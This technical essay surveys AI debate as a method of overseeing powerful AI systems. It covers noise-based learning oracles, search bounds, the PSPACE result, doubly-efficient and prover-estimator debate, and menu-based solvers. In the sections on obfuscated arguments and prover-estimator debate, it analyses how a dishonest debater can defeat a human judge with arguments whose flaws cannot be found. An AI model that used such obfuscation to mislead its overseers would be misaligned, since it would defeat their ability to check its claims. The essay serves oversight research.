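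*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to independent noise and instead builds the noise from a manageable number of random data points. In a debate, this would mean adding some invented statements by Bob to the list, each with a random positive or negative weight, and asking an ordinary best-response oracle for Alice's best reply. Similar statements by Alice would then receive similar noise, and nobody would have to go through all N of her statements.

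This substitute also assumes that Bob never makes any statement with more than 1/σ times its probability under a known reference distribution. In the version of Block and colleagues for yes-or-no predictions, regret grows with √(T/σ), apart from a logarithmic factor and a measure of how complex the options are. If the reference distribution is uniform over all statements of 150 tokens and Bob keeps repeating one of them, then 1/σ is 10^705 and the guarantee is useless. A language model's own distribution would be a better reference, but Bob could still win by making statements to which the model assigns very low probability. Block and colleagues also prove, using Hazan and Koren's method, that algorithms of this type need time of about √(1/σ), which is √N again when 1/σ is as large as N.

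### Whether a language model can be the oracle

In an early version of their paper, Chen and colleagues treat a future AI as a best-response oracle that searches the payoff matrix very quickly, reasoning that superhuman AI should have vastly more computing power. But no hardware could go through 10^705 statements, so such a system would have to find good replies by understanding the judge.

Language models easily meet the paper's requirement that a strategy be quick to sample from. A mixed strategy over N statements is too long to write down, so the appendix allows any strategy from which a program can draw a statement in time that grows only with log N. Its examples are a single statement, a uniform choice among all N, a distribution over a few statements, and mixtures of a few of these. A language model's distribution also qualifies because the model draws a statement of 150 tokens in 150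 steps.

The model also adds noise in a similar way. Sampling a token from its predictions is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. This takes only 50,000 random numbers per token, or 7.5 million for the whole statement, and it samples correctly from the model's distribution over all 10^705 statements. In effect, the model is already a smooth oracle for a game in which a statement's payoff is its log-probability under the model. For the model to be a smooth oracle for the debate, those log-probabilities would have to equal, up to an additive constant, η times each statement's total payoff against everything Bob has said so far. Ordinary training on text doesn't produce this, and whether training on verdicts can is an empirical question.

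A trained model would start with a large advantage over the algorithm. Suppose ten tokens at each position are sensible and sensible statements win half a point more per round than gibberish. Sensible statements are so rare among all possible ones that, with η = 0.1, the smooth oracle would return mostly gibberish for the first 25,000 rounds. A language model avoids gibberish from the beginning, but it also starts with very little probability on unusual statements, so it may take a long time to find the best reply if that reply is unusual.

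A real model would only approximate the oracle, and how much this matters depends on the kind of error. Hazan says that the oracle's answers need only follow approximately the right distribution. If the model draws from the correct distribution except for a fraction δ of the time, Alice's average regret rises by at most δ. But checking this condition requires knowing the correct distribution. A more natural test is whether the model's reply scores nearly as well as the best one. The guarantee of Block and colleagues covers that kind of error, but it requires much more accuracy. If each reply comes within ζ of the best *total* over all past rounds, the average regret rises by about ζ. Over 162,000 rounds, a tolerance of 0.1 in the total allows an average error of less than one millionth per round. Larger errors might do no harm in practice, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

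### Debates with added noise

Chen and colleagues presented their work at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, along with experiments on whether noise helps real debaters. They took 100 random questions from the easy part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. After each round, the judge gave the probability that each answer was correct, then either voted or asked for another round, with a maximum of five rounds. gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, played all three roles.

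In the control condition, the debaters always chose the most likely next token. In the reward noise condition, each debater saw the judge's probabilities shifted by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the debater sampling condition, the debaters sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.8, so they occasionally chose less likely ones. A third noise condition combined the two.

Chen and colleagues report that the judge chose the correct answer more often under all three conditions than in the control. The increase was largest for the combination (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test), which also reduced the number of debates without a verdict (p = 0.035). The judge almost always used all five rounds, and its probabilities moved clearly away from one half only after a reminder that it was in the last round. The paper concludes that noise clearly helps, in line with the theory.

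The statistical evidence for this is weak. With three noisy conditions compared against one control, a p-value of 0.045 would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it. The published transcripts also show that the judge was unreliable. On a question about why an article lists so many prices, it favoured one answer in the control condition and the opposite answer with reward noise, siding with Debater A both times.

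A simpler explanation for any improvement is that random sampling helps to stop the debaters repeating themselves. In the control transcript, both debaters offer the same quotation in each of the last three rounds, although their instructions forbid repeating quotations. Models that always choose the most likely token easily fall into such loops. With less repetition, the judge has more evidence to consider and is less likely to end at 50–50, which the experiment counted as no answer.

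The experiment doesn't test the algorithm. The debaters didn't learn from one question to the next, and nothing searched for the best reply to a record of earlier debates. Reward noise changed the score shown to a debater for what it had already said, whereas the smooth oracle adds noise to the payoff of every statement the debater could make.

### One choice or many turns

The experimental debates had several rounds, but in the theory each debater chooses once from N options and then learns the payoff. If Bob hears Alice before he replies, each of his options is a complete plan, with a reply to everything she might say. That makes ln N about 10^708, so the method would need far too many iterations and the oracle's answers would be too long to write down.

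If the debaters instead choose among neural networks with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln N is at most about 11 billion. With ε = 0.1, follow the perturbed leader would need on the order of a trillion rounds. In each round, the oracle would have to return the best of all such networks against every network the opponent had used before, with noise added to each candidate's score. The closest practical equivalent to one oracle call is a complete training run, which is not guaranteed to find the best network.

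## Debates with visible statements: look-ahead search, PSPACE and cheap honest play

When both debaters hear every statement, neither has any reason to randomise. If the judge always names a winner, one of the two can win whatever the other says, and backward induction can determine which one from the verdicts at every leaf of the game tree. A solver often needs fewer verdicts, because once it finds a reply from Bob that refutes a statement of Alice's, it can ignore his other possible replies to that statement.

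### Alpha-beta pruning and the size of a proof

Alpha-beta pruning, the classic search method of chess programs, exploits this. In the two-word debate, after the envelopes have revealed "glaciers" and "beaches", Alice can reply "passport" or "crowds". If she replies "passport", Bob can leave her with 0.9 by answering "express" or with 1 by answering "quiet", so "passport" is worth 0.9 to her. The search then checks "crowds, express", which would leave her with only 0.8, so it can reject "crowds" without the verdict on "crowds, quiet". If it had started with "crowds", which is worth 0.6, it would have needed all four verdicts, because neither answer to "passport" brings her below 0.6.

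In 1975, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out how much this can save. If a debate lasts d statements and each speaker has b options, alpha-beta pruning reads at least

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. With two options and two statements this gives three leaves, as in the example. The search reaches the minimum only if it tries the best statements first, so it needs a good idea of the answer before it starts.

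The formula counts the leaves of the two plans a solver needs for a proof. The first plan shows that Alice can guarantee a certain payoff, so it must include a reply to everything Bob might say. It fixes her own statements, so its number of leaves grows by a factor of b only when Bob speaks. The second is a similar plan for Bob, which shows that Alice can't get more. The formula subtracts 1 because the plans share exactly one leaf, the one they reach when they are played against each other. If the judge only names a winner, the winner's plan is enough.

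For six statements of 150 tokens, b is about 10^705, so even the best case requires about 10^2115 leaves, roughly the square root of the 10^4229 in the tree. A computer that can read 10^15 verdicts could therefore solve a debate of six tokens instead of three.

A search that tries statements in an unlucky order may have to read every leaf. Michael Saks and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that choosing the order at random helps in binary trees, where each speaker has two options. Even on the hardest such tree with n leaves, each marked with a winner, the search reads on the order of n^0.753 leaves on average. No randomised method that always gives the right answer can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

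Wider trees benefit much less. If only one of Bob's b replies refutes a statement, a random search finds it after trying about half of them, which halves the work at that turn. Over six statements, the work falls by a factor of at most about 64. The following table applies these results to debates in which the judge names a winner. Its best-case column counts both players' plans, although one player's plan would be enough.

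| Debate | All leaves | Best case for alpha-beta | Random order, worst case on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten statements, two options each | 1,024 | 63 | 205 |
| Six statements of 150 tokens, ten choices per token | 10^900 | 10^450 | 10^898 |
| Six statements of 150 tokens, full vocabulary | 10^4229 | 10^2115 | 10^4228 |

Search can still produce strong play without proving who wins. Irving and colleagues tried this with debates about images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed in turn. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one that it had to name in advance. A digit has around 150 inked pixels, so there are about 10^13 possible sequences of six.

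The debaters chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which played out 10,000 trial debates from the current position and concentrated on the moves that had done well so far. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, or 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the debate. The search worked with about 150 options per move and could query the judge thousands of times for each move. A text debate offers 10^705 options per statement, and a human judge is far slower.

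### Debate with a known judge decides exactly PSPACE

The bounds for alpha-beta pruning assume that a solver can learn about a leaf only by reading its verdict. A solver that knows how the judge works might find a shortcut. In the prime-counting debate, for example, it can use arithmetic to merge transcripts. Irving and colleagues determine which questions optimal debate can settle when the judge is a known program whose running time is polynomial in the length of the transcript.

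They build up from short debates. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she has said x and Bob has replied y. With no statements at all, the judge must answer alone, which covers the problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, she wins when some x convinces the judge, written ∃x H(q, x). This is the form of the problems in NP. If Bob may reply, she wins when some x convinces the judge whatever y Bob chooses:

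∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each further statement adds the quantifier ∃ ("there is") for Alice or ∀ ("for all") for Bob. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the resulting class of problems is PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A debate of three one-word statements shows how such a formula works as a game:

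∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The debaters take turns declaring x, y and z true or false, and Alice wins if the whole formula is true. She should declare x true, which makes the first bracket true. The other two brackets require y and z to differ, so she waits for Bob to choose y and picks the opposite for z. Her plan covers two of the eight leaves, one for each of Bob's choices. If she had to choose z before hearing y, Bob could copy her choice and win.

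A textbook theorem shows how to translate every problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind, with only a polynomial increase in length. The idea resembles the prime-counting debate. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory can run for up to 2^1000 steps before it repeats itself. Alice claims that the computer ends with a certain result, and she describes its memory at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice describes the memory at the middle of that half, and so on. After 1,000 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check.

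Debate also can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a solver can work through the tree one transcript at a time. It stores only the current transcript and, for each turn, whether it has found a winning option for the speaker. For the six-statement debate, this takes about two kilobytes, plus the memory the judge needs. This avoids the linear program's memory problem, but the solver still needs far too much time.

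An algorithm that could name the winner of any such debate in time polynomial in the length of the transcript could also solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. P would then equal PSPACE and, since NP lies between the two, P would also equal NP. Most theorists think P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. This result is weaker than the bounds for alpha-beta pruning in that it depends on an unproven assumption, but stronger in that it also applies to a solver that can read the judge's code.

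The main theoretical argument for debate relies on the same result. Irving and colleagues want a judge with limited abilities to settle questions far beyond those abilities, and with optimal debate a polynomial-time judge could settle any question in PSPACE. If all such debates could be solved in polynomial time, every question they could settle would be in P, so debate can take the judge beyond P only if some debates are hard to solve. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

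### Whether real questions resemble the worst case

The PSPACE result, like the hardness results for circuit games, concerns only the worst case. It is therefore fair to object, up to a point, that nobody needs an AI system to win debates about contrived logical formulas. Computers play Go better than any human, although Go with a limit on the number of moves is among the PSPACE problems that Irving and colleagues list.

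But debaters have some control over what their opponents have to check, because they choose their own arguments. A dishonest debater can answer an easy question with an argument that is hard to refute, so the typical difficulty of people's questions is weak evidence of how hard such arguments are.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters admit ignorance if they can defend the admission. Suppose the debate is about who wins a certain board game, and the debaters may play only 100 moves. Alice can claim that the game takes too long to resolve. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob fails to win within 100 moves, Alice's admission was justified. This could let debaters honestly decline to answer some unanswerable questions. But if ignorance is too easy to defend, debaters will plead it all the time and the debate will be useless.

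### Doubly-efficient debate

A developer can also choose the rules so that the honest debater can win with little computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines this goal formally. Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Whoever is right must be able to win with a strategy that takes polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must do much less work than the debaters and consult people only a few times, ideally a number that doesn't grow with the length of the task.

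The PSPACE argument doesn't meet this standard, because an honest Alice might have to run 2^999 steps to describe a computer's memory halfway through a 2^1000-step computation.

The main protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts from a known procedure for answering the question in T steps. Their example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Some steps are mechanical, while others, such as deciding whether a study is clearly flawed, call for human judgement. The debate then has three stages:

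1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Where it calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the earlier results it uses. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If the answer is yes, Alice's honest record contains no mistake for Bob to find. If the answer is no, any record that ends in yes must contain a mistake, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice, because it can't remove the mistake.

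Under the theorem, each honest debater needs time of order T log T. The judge needs time of order l log T, where l is the length of the longest question put to a person, and asks at most one such question. Suppose the procedure has a million steps and each produces one bit. Alice then has 2^1,000,000 possible records to choose from, so the game tree is far larger than that of the six-statement debate. Honest debaters can still play perfectly with little computation, because each only needs to run the procedure once and Bob can name a step in 20 bits.

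The judge in this protocol doesn't read the whole transcript. For a judge who must read everything, the paper gives a version of the halving method from the PSPACE argument. Its honest debaters also need time of order T log T, which is feasible because T is now polynomial. The judge reads about log T snapshots of the computer's memory and checks the last disputed step.

People also disagree with each other and with themselves, and small errors in a million predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. To handle this, another version of the protocol has Alice state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. The debaters jointly generate a random number that neither controls, which determines the answer the procedure uses. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge repeatedly asks people that question and compares their answers with Alice's figure. The honest side wins with probability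 at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

That version requires the conclusion not to depend too delicately on the individual judgements. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ for some fixed K. The number of human answers grows with K² but not with T, though it can still be very large. For K = 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The constants are loose, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different ones in a version of the proof that they checked by computer.

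Both protocols assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that the procedure is known. If the task is to find something, such as a plan that meets certain conditions, the theorem covers only the argument that the plan is good. It assumes that the honest debater already has the plan and doesn't count the work of finding it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The procedure must also be short enough to write out in steps a person could judge. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), explains why this may fail for an AI system that has learned efficient shortcuts from vast amounts of text. The system might need only a few steps of its own, while a version a person could check might be as long as the text it learned from.

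The natural remedy is recursion. Alice writes a short argument whose steps only an AI system can judge, Bob picks one, and Alice expands that step into simpler ones. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check, the full version has a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000.

But Bob has to know which step to pick. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

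The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the roughly 10^300 candidates into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty.

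Bob therefore has to guess which range contains the factor. Alice divides the range he picks into ten, and he guesses again. His chance of reaching the factor after 300 rounds is 10^−300. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she only has to repeat that there is none. Her argument has turned a question that was easy for both of them into one that neither can solve.

The judge can't let Bob win just for saying there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument, and in general the judge has no independent test like Miller–Rabin to tell the two cases apart.

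*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. He picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer and she doesn't, so he can catch her if she claims to know. Bob must therefore be able to produce problems that look like the ones in the debate but whose solutions he knows, which isn't always possible. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data unpredictably, producing a solved example is as hard as solving one. Alice could also admit that she doesn't know the answer to Bob's problem, and he would then have to show that it is as hard as the one in the debate. The post offers no general way to do this.

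### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim further, Bob gives new probabilities, and the process repeats for d levels.

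At each level, Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the subclaim that Alice picked earlier. Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference between this probability and Bob's previous estimate if the change is in the direction she predicted, and loses in the same proportion if it is in the other direction. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice also receives a small initial reward that depends on whether her answer matches Bob's opening estimate. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

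In the factoring example, Bob begins by saying that the number is certainly not prime. The factor could be in any of the ten ranges, so he gives each range a 0.9 probability of containing no factor. Alice must pick a range and say in which direction he is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. When she divides the range into ten parts, he splits the 0.1 probability of a factor evenly among them, so each has a 0.99 probability of containing none. These estimates still imply 0.9 for the whole range, so she gains nothing. At the end a person checks a single candidate, and on average she gains nothing from that either.

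The main theorem compares an honest Alice with a dishonest one. If she answers correctly, can answer every subclaim and divides her claims in a stable way (a condition explained below), she can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful. The number ρ measures stability, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In the other direction, for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

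p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where p is the proportion of questions that she answers correctly and η is a small error. If η is much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), she can match an honest Alice's payoff only by answering almost every question correctly.

Bob's strategy takes a circuit with on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

gates, where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. His computing needs are therefore a limited multiple of hers, even if she builds her argument from problems that neither of them can solve. He can stay within this limit because he only has to give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth on average. This part of the theorem doesn't require stable arguments, so an unstable one gives a dishonest Alice no advantage.

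The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relied on the protocol before the correction appeared.

### What stability requires

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so the claim is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

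The argument about prime numbers is much less stable. Suppose the 600-digit number is prime. Bob can give the same estimates as before, with a probability of 0.9 for each range. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, but together they change the answer from certainly prime to certainly not prime, so ρ is 10. Alice can point out an error, but it is ten times smaller than the one at the level above. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ at every level. Over 300 levels, this leaves an honest Alice with a guaranteed payoff of only 10^−301, which is too small to distinguish from a liar's.

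This is a drawback of the protection against obfuscation. Bob's estimates for a prime number look the same as his estimates for a product of two secret primes, so the protocol can't reward Alice for one without rewarding her for the other. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the result as no answer instead of a false one. Alice can still win if she finds a more stable argument for the same claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that evidence from many noisy studies will often be stable, but that mathematical proofs often won't be, since every step has to hold. They suggest using computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate.

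Stable arguments also make training more practical. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate with d levels and q subclaims at each level, he would need about q^d debates to catch a single hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. With five levels, 20 subclaims each and ρ = 4, the number of debates falls from 3.2 million to about 1,000.

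But the formula for the size of Bob's circuit contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 10^18 when q is 20, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The theorem treats q as a small fixed number, but its advantage over ordinary recursion is largest when q is much larger than ρ. These are upper bounds, so Bob might manage with a smaller circuit. They limit his computation in principle but don't show that it is practical.

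### A small strategy that nobody can compute

The proof that Bob has such a circuit uses online gradient descent, a no-regret learning algorithm. The algorithm starts with an estimate that gives every combination of answers the same probability. It then looks for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that on average distinguishes the estimates from the truth, adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference, and repeats. A regret bound shows that no such test remains after a number of rounds proportional to 2^q/δ², where δ is the smallest difference that counts. Each round adds a limited number of gates to Bob's circuit, so the finished circuit is small.

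The algorithm needs the true answers to check whether a test distinguishes Bob's estimates from them. In the factoring example, it would need the locations of the factors, which neither debater can work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this algorithm in practice, because getting the true answers takes exponential computing power. The algorithm proves that an efficient strategy exists, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find one.

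In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, the instructions for the task specify how each debater should play, and only the plan or solution may be hard to find. In prover-estimator debate, Bob would have to learn good estimates from the outcomes of debates, and the theorem leaves open whether training can achieve this. His circuit also depends on Alice's strategy, so he may need a new one whenever training changes her strategy.

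## Solving the debate on a short list of arguments

Almost none of the 10^705 possible statements of 150 tokens would help a debater. If only a few hundred matter and somebody can find them, the game limited to those statements may be small enough to solve exactly. A learning algorithm could find them during play, or a language model could propose them before the solver starts.

### The hidden game problem

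Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, study the case in which Alice has a set R of r good statements but doesn't know which ones they are. Her payoff matrix has the form

A = A₀ + ρA₁,

where A₀(i, j) is 1 if statement i belongs to R and 0 otherwise, A₁ contains arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, and ρ is a constant below 1. With ρ = 0.5, a good statement earns between 1 and 1.5 whatever Bob says, and any other statement earns at most 0.5. The earlier bound by Chen and colleagues was useful only if statements outside the set earned almost nothing.

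The basic algorithm keeps a list of candidates and works as follows:

1. Start the list with one arbitrary statement.
2. For each statement i on the list, weight the past rounds by how likely Alice was to say i in them. Ask a best-response oracle which statement would have done best in those weighted rounds, and add it to the list.
3. If the list has grown, restart a learner that chooses among the listed statements. Otherwise let the learner continue.
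4. Play what the learner recommends, observe the payoffs and return to step 2.

Every statement on the list after the arbitrary first one is in R, because the oracle returns a best response and a bad statement is never a best response. A bad statement earns at most ρ in each round, while any good statement earns at least 1, so the good statement has the higher total.

On r statements, a standard learner for step 3 has swap regret of order √(T r log r) after T rounds. The list can grow at most about r times, and each restart can cost that much again, which gives

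r √(T r log r) = √(T r³ log r).

If an oracle call counts as one step, the time per round doesn't depend on N. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 2.4 million rounds when r is 20 and about 690 billion when r is 1,000.

The published algorithm adds statements to its list only during the first log T rounds (about 17 when T is 162,000), which leaves a gap in the argument. Bob can play so that one good statement is best for 17 rounds, then switch to favouring another. The second statement never joins the list, and the basic algorithm's swap regret grows in proportion to T. Adding statements in any round closes the gap, because a set of r good statements allows only about r additions.

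Buzaglo and colleagues also run the basic algorithm alongside follow the perturbed leader, which uses a smooth oracle. The combination keeps external regret at order √(T log N) even if no hidden set exists. Low external regret is enough in a zero-sum debate, so swap regret matters less. By these formulas, the list-building part needs fewer rounds than follow the perturbed leader only if r is at most nine. Its main advantage is that it can use an ordinary best-response oracle and still avoid Hazan and Koren's √N bound.

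### Whether good arguments beat all others

AI debate is the paper's leading example, but the two debaters can't both have a hidden set in a game whose payoffs add up to a constant. If both make good statements, each earns at least 1, so the payoffs add up to at least 2. If both make bad statements, each earns at most ρ, so the payoffs add up to at most 2ρ, which is less than 2. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't remove the contradiction.

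The proof also works under the weaker condition that, against each statement of Bob's, every good statement of Alice's does better than every bad one. Buzaglo and colleagues have in mind sets such as all grammatical and relevant sentences, and a relevant sentence probably beats gibberish whatever the opponent says. But this set is enormous. With ten sensible tokens at each position, r is 10^150 and the bound is more than 10^454 rounds.

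A short list would have to contain only the strongest arguments, and these often work against just one claim. In the simultaneous holiday debate, Bob's passport objection always wins against Bali and always loses against Alaska. If the objection is in his hidden set of good statements, every statement outside the set must do worse than it against Alaska. Nothing does worse than a certain loss, so no statement can be outside the set. If the objection is not in the set, every statement in the set must do better than it against Bali. Nothing does better than a certain win, so the set would be empty. Bob's only possible hidden set is therefore the set of all his statements.

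Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be too restrictive outside settings like debate, and suggest letting the good set depend on the opponent's action. The passport objection shows that debate needs this extension too, because a rebuttal's value depends on what it answers.

### Menus of candidate arguments

A developer can avoid the assumption by asking a language model for a short list of candidate statements at each turn and solving the game in which debaters must choose from these lists. With 20 candidates for each of six statements, the tree has 20^6 = 64 million leaves. If a model takes a millisecond per verdict, one processor can judge every leaf in about 18 hours, and backward induction then takes seconds. Alpha-beta pruning would need only 15,999 verdicts in the best case.

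Writing the candidates is likely to take more compute than judging the transcripts. Each menu depends on what the debaters have already said, so the model must write a new one at each of about 3.4 million positions. That comes to 67 million statements, or 10 billion tokens, for one question.

Poker researchers call this kind of restriction, such as limiting the bet sizes, action abstraction. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) contrasts it with information abstraction, which merges situations that a player could otherwise tell apart, such as holding different but equivalent hands.

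Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built a debater called TreeDebater that plans on menus. Before a debate, a language model proposes claims, counterarguments to each claim, replies to the counterarguments, and so on. The program scores each argument as

own score − γ × (score of the strongest counterargument),

where γ is a discount for the chance that the opponent doesn't pursue the point. The score of a counterargument takes account of the replies to it in the same way, for as many turns as remain. The scores come from models that rate how well one argument attacks or supports another, so nobody has to judge whole transcripts.

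Human judges compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system that used the same language model. They preferred TreeDebater 1.5 times as often as Agent4Debate for single speeches and 3.5 times as often for whole debates. Planning on a short list of arguments can therefore help a debater persuade people. The tests didn't measure how TreeDebater would fare against an opponent that searches for its weak points, and the debate motions had no correct answers.

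### Solvers that steer language models

TreeDebater uses look-ahead to choose material for its speeches. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, instead compute an equilibrium and pass its recommendation to a language model. They treat scheduling a meeting, trading fruit and debating as games. In the debate game, each debater chooses among instructions for three styles of argument: logos (reason), ethos (the speaker's authority) and pathos (emotion). The model then writes a message in the chosen style. The game tree treats the wording of that message as a chance move and includes only a limited number of sampled messages for each instruction. At the end of the debate, another language model gives each debater a payoff of 0 or 1.

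Gemp and colleagues solved 200 generated games of each type with counterfactual regret minimization. They compared the solver's strategies with a baseline in which the model could argue in any style. In debate, a player who switched from the baseline to the solver's strategy gained 0.106 on average when the opponent stayed with the baseline. When both players used the solver's strategy, a player could gain only 0.024 by deviating. The corresponding figures were 0.037 and 0.010 in the meeting games and 0.038 and 0.009 in the fruit games.

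The 0.024 covers only deviations within the game that the solver saw. It does not account for an opponent with a better fact or a fourth style. The three styles were also less distinct than their names suggest, so they may offer less choice than they appear to. When the larger of two PaLM 2 models tried to identify the style of 18,165 debate messages, it matched the instruction 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It recognised logos 96% of the time, but ethos only 37% and pathos only 32%. The equilibrium over instructions can still be correct, since the solver uses the payoffs of the messages that the model actually wrote.

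The payoffs are also uncertain. Gemp and colleagues checked the model that assigned the payoffs against known answers for trades and meetings, but they report no such check for debate.

In poker, a solver can also provide training data. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports that training language models on solutions to two-player no-limit hold'em reduced the distance between the models' move probabilities and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. The solver's strategies were close to an equilibrium, within 0.3% of the pot. Nobody has a reference solution of comparable quality for a text debate.

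*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses an equilibrium to choose among a model's candidate answers. One player, the generator, receives an instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one of the candidates. The other, the discriminator, sees only that answer and guesses the instruction. Both earn 1 if the guess is right, so they cooperate, unlike the players in a debate.

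On its own, the game has absurd equilibria. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players could use "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and both would earn the full payoff. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise strategies that move far from the language model's original judgements. The knowledge that favours Honolulu comes from the model, and the game only makes the model's two ways of judging answers agree.

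With four candidates, 5,000 rounds of learning take about a fifth of a second. On RACE-High, a test of reading comprehension, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, from 47.9% to 62.8%. The questions were multiple choice, so the list always contained the right answer. For school mathematics, the model had to sample 20 solutions of its own, and no ranking method can choose an answer that is missing from the list. The method scored 23.0% there, compared with 22.5% for a simple majority vote. Sampled lists don't always limit the gain this much. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method raised the same model's score from 33.1% to 38.6% with ten sampled answers.

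### Grouping arguments by embeddings

Bob may say something that isn't on his menu. Alice can then either solve the rest of the debate again or treat his statement as the most similar one on the menu. The second option requires a measure of similarity, which would also help her remove near-duplicates from a menu. An embedding provides one by representing each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually have lists that are close together.

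Kim and Sandholm (2026) tested embeddings on small poker games in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*. They solved a version of Kuhn poker with 256 cards and generated a billion hands of equilibrium play. From these hands, they fitted a vector to every card and action with GloVe, a method that learns from which words occur together. They then grouped cards with nearby vectors, solved the smaller game and measured how exploitable its solution was in the original. In a second game, with 13 ranks of cards, they used ready-made embeddings from OpenAI and Google.

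In both games, embeddings generally produced less exploitable strategies than random groups of cards, but they did worse than sorting the hands by strength and dividing them into equal groups. The experiments grouped only the cards players received, not the players' moves, so they don't show whether embeddings can safely merge arguments. Generating training data from an equilibrium also requires a solved game, so Kim and Sandholm suggest using records of human play for larger games.

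A debate solver needs to know which arguments have similar consequences, and their chess examples illustrate why similar wording is a poor guide to this. In chess notation, "Qf7+" means that the queen moves to f7 and gives check. In OpenAI's embedding, two of its closest neighbours are "Qf7", which doesn't give check, and "Qf7#", which is checkmate and ends the game. GloVe vectors fitted to actual chess games did better, since all seven nearest neighbours were other queen moves that gave check.

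### One omitted rebuttal

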